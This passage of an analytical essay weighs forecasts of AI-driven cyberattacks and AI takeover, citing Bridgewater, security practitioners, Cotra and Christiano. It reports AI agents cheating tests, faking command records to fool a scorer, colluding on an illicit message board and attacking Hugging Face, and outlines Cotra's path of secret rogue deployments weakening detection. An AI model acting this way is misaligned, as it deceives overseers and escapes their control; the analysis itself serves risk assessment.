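- Defenders had a head start between the launch of Anthropic's restricted-access programme and the release of capable open-weight models that summer, and are unlikely to get another.
- Developers are using AI to write so much new code that the number of flaws grows faster than anyone can fix them.

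Attar and Habib also say that people still supervise most AI-assisted attacks, though they expect this to change as open-weight models improve.

Bridgewater's claim that exploitation is already surging conflicts with what British officials had said ten days earlier. Attar and Habib counted incidents using public disclosures, press coverage and company filings, then adjusted the counts for late reporting. Growing press interest in AI could inflate such counts, but officials may also be slow to notice a real rise. Better incident data could settle the disagreement, because it is about the present.

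The forecast is harder to assess, partly because "economically destabilizing" could describe a worm that causes $10 billion in damage or a week-long payments outage. Attar and Habib left potential impacts to a later piece. One in three may also be a cautious planning assumption rather than Bridgewater's best guess, since investors who wait for clear evidence would react too late and so have reason to prepare even for an attack they think fairly unlikely.

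*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security agreed that cyberattacks would be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. The leaders' best case was regular outages and small scares, such as a day without bank access or air travel. They predicted frequent disruption more than catastrophe, and the forecast is so broad that almost any year with serious cyberattacks would confirm it. Most of the interviewees are also anonymous, so readers cannot check how accurate their past forecasts were.

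### Security practitioners who expect more of the same

Easterly argues that AI mostly scales up existing weaknesses, so attackers won't need new kinds of flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no fully autonomous attacks, but Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that the risk remained because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits with less expertise. Robert Lee's advice to fix basic weaknesses first also fits this view.

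Most of what happened in 2026 supports them, since AI agents broke into systems mainly through weaknesses that defenders already knew about. But attacks that use known methods can still do more damage than earlier ones, as NotPetya did.

Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that the biggest attack would hit one industry or a few targets, because it makes no sense to use up the best weapons on everything. This is a sensible prediction about attackers who stay in control of their AI agents, but agents that nobody directs have no such reason to hold back and might attack whatever they can reach.

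### Cotra and Christiano on losing control

The most alarming forecasts come from researchers whose main worry is AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, published a personal estimate of where such behaviour could lead. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within six months, which means by about the end of February 2027, AI agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, a group of agents that keeps running there in secret and without permission.
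2. Another increase in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness like the one seen in July could make agents try hard to do this.
3. The hidden agents could draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
4. As the company handed more work to AI, they could gain control of its future models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those models.

Cotra calls the ability in the first step likely, but the path from there to a takeover only plausible. The difference matters because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance that all four happen would be 24 percent.

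She also wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the incident's seriousness with that of the cheating cases known six months earlier, not estimating a probability. In those earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked up its answers. In July, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one illicit message board in under a week. About 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators studied contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another.

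The evidence that agents can cooperate and deceive is strong. The six-month forecast is much less certain, because it extrapolates from very few incidents. Cotra also notes that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. An agent that did try to hide from people might be harder to catch, but nobody has yet seen one stay hidden for long inside an AI company.

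Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, went further in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, so they learn to cheat the grading. The July agents did much the same, since most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how to deceive their scorer. That supports Christiano's explanation of how a takeover could come about, but not his three-year timeframe. "High risk" is also hard to interpret without a number, because even a 10 percent chance of a takeover would be high.

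Neither forecast requires a malicious operator, so neither estimates how likely criminals or states are to launch attacks. Both are still relevant to a swarm nobody can stop. Agents hidden in an AI company would have the newest models and the computing power to run them, which a botnet of household devices lacks. But the company owns the hardware and could switch it off once it found them.

### Whose forecasts have held up?

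People who warned of cyber catastrophes have mostly been too early. Leon Panetta, one of the former officials Axios interviewed, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012, when he was US defence secretary. No cyberattack on the United States has come close to that since. In Johansmeyer's loss record, every catastrophe since 2009 has been smaller than the average for the whole record.

Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too slow than too fast. The dates in GovAI's survey looked conservative within months, and the February finding that no fully autonomous attack had been reported was out of date before the end of the year. The number of people who want to cause a catastrophe, however, apparently hasn't exceeded expectations. This is a reason to trust forecasts of faster and more frequent crime, which depend mainly on AI's abilities, more than forecasts of catastrophes that also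 require someone to want mass destruction. The main exception is a catastrophe caused by accident, which doesn't require that intent.

Almost everyone making these forecasts has a reason to lean towards high estimates. Security companies sell protection, and an AI developer's warning can also advertise its models. Officials get more blame for an attack they failed to predict than for a false alarm. Researchers who choose to work on AI risk tend to think it is high already. Halstead and Righetti work in that field too, but they publish their inputs, so sceptics can replace the numbers they doubt, and they reject some of their own survey's more alarming results.

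Exploit prices are a useful early sign of whether ordinary hackers can write elite exploits with AI, because the added supply should make prices collapse. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and one broker's highest advertised price has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. A preliminary count by Halstead and Righetti is less reassuring. It found about five elite exploits in real attacks in 2025, compared with about four in the previous five years combined.

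Cotra's forecast is harder to test by waiting, because a successful rogue deployment would be secret, so a lack of reported incidents in February would not refute it. AI companies could learn more by instructing agents to hide in a copy of the company's systems and measuring how often its monitoring detects them.

If everyone would notice an attack, a year without one should change opinions only a little. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Bridgewater's estimate of one in three and to a 4 percent yearly risk, and treats both as forecasts of the same event. Their credence in the higher figure should fall from 50 to 41 percent after one year without an attack, and to 25 percent after three. An attack in the first year should instead raise it to 89 percent.
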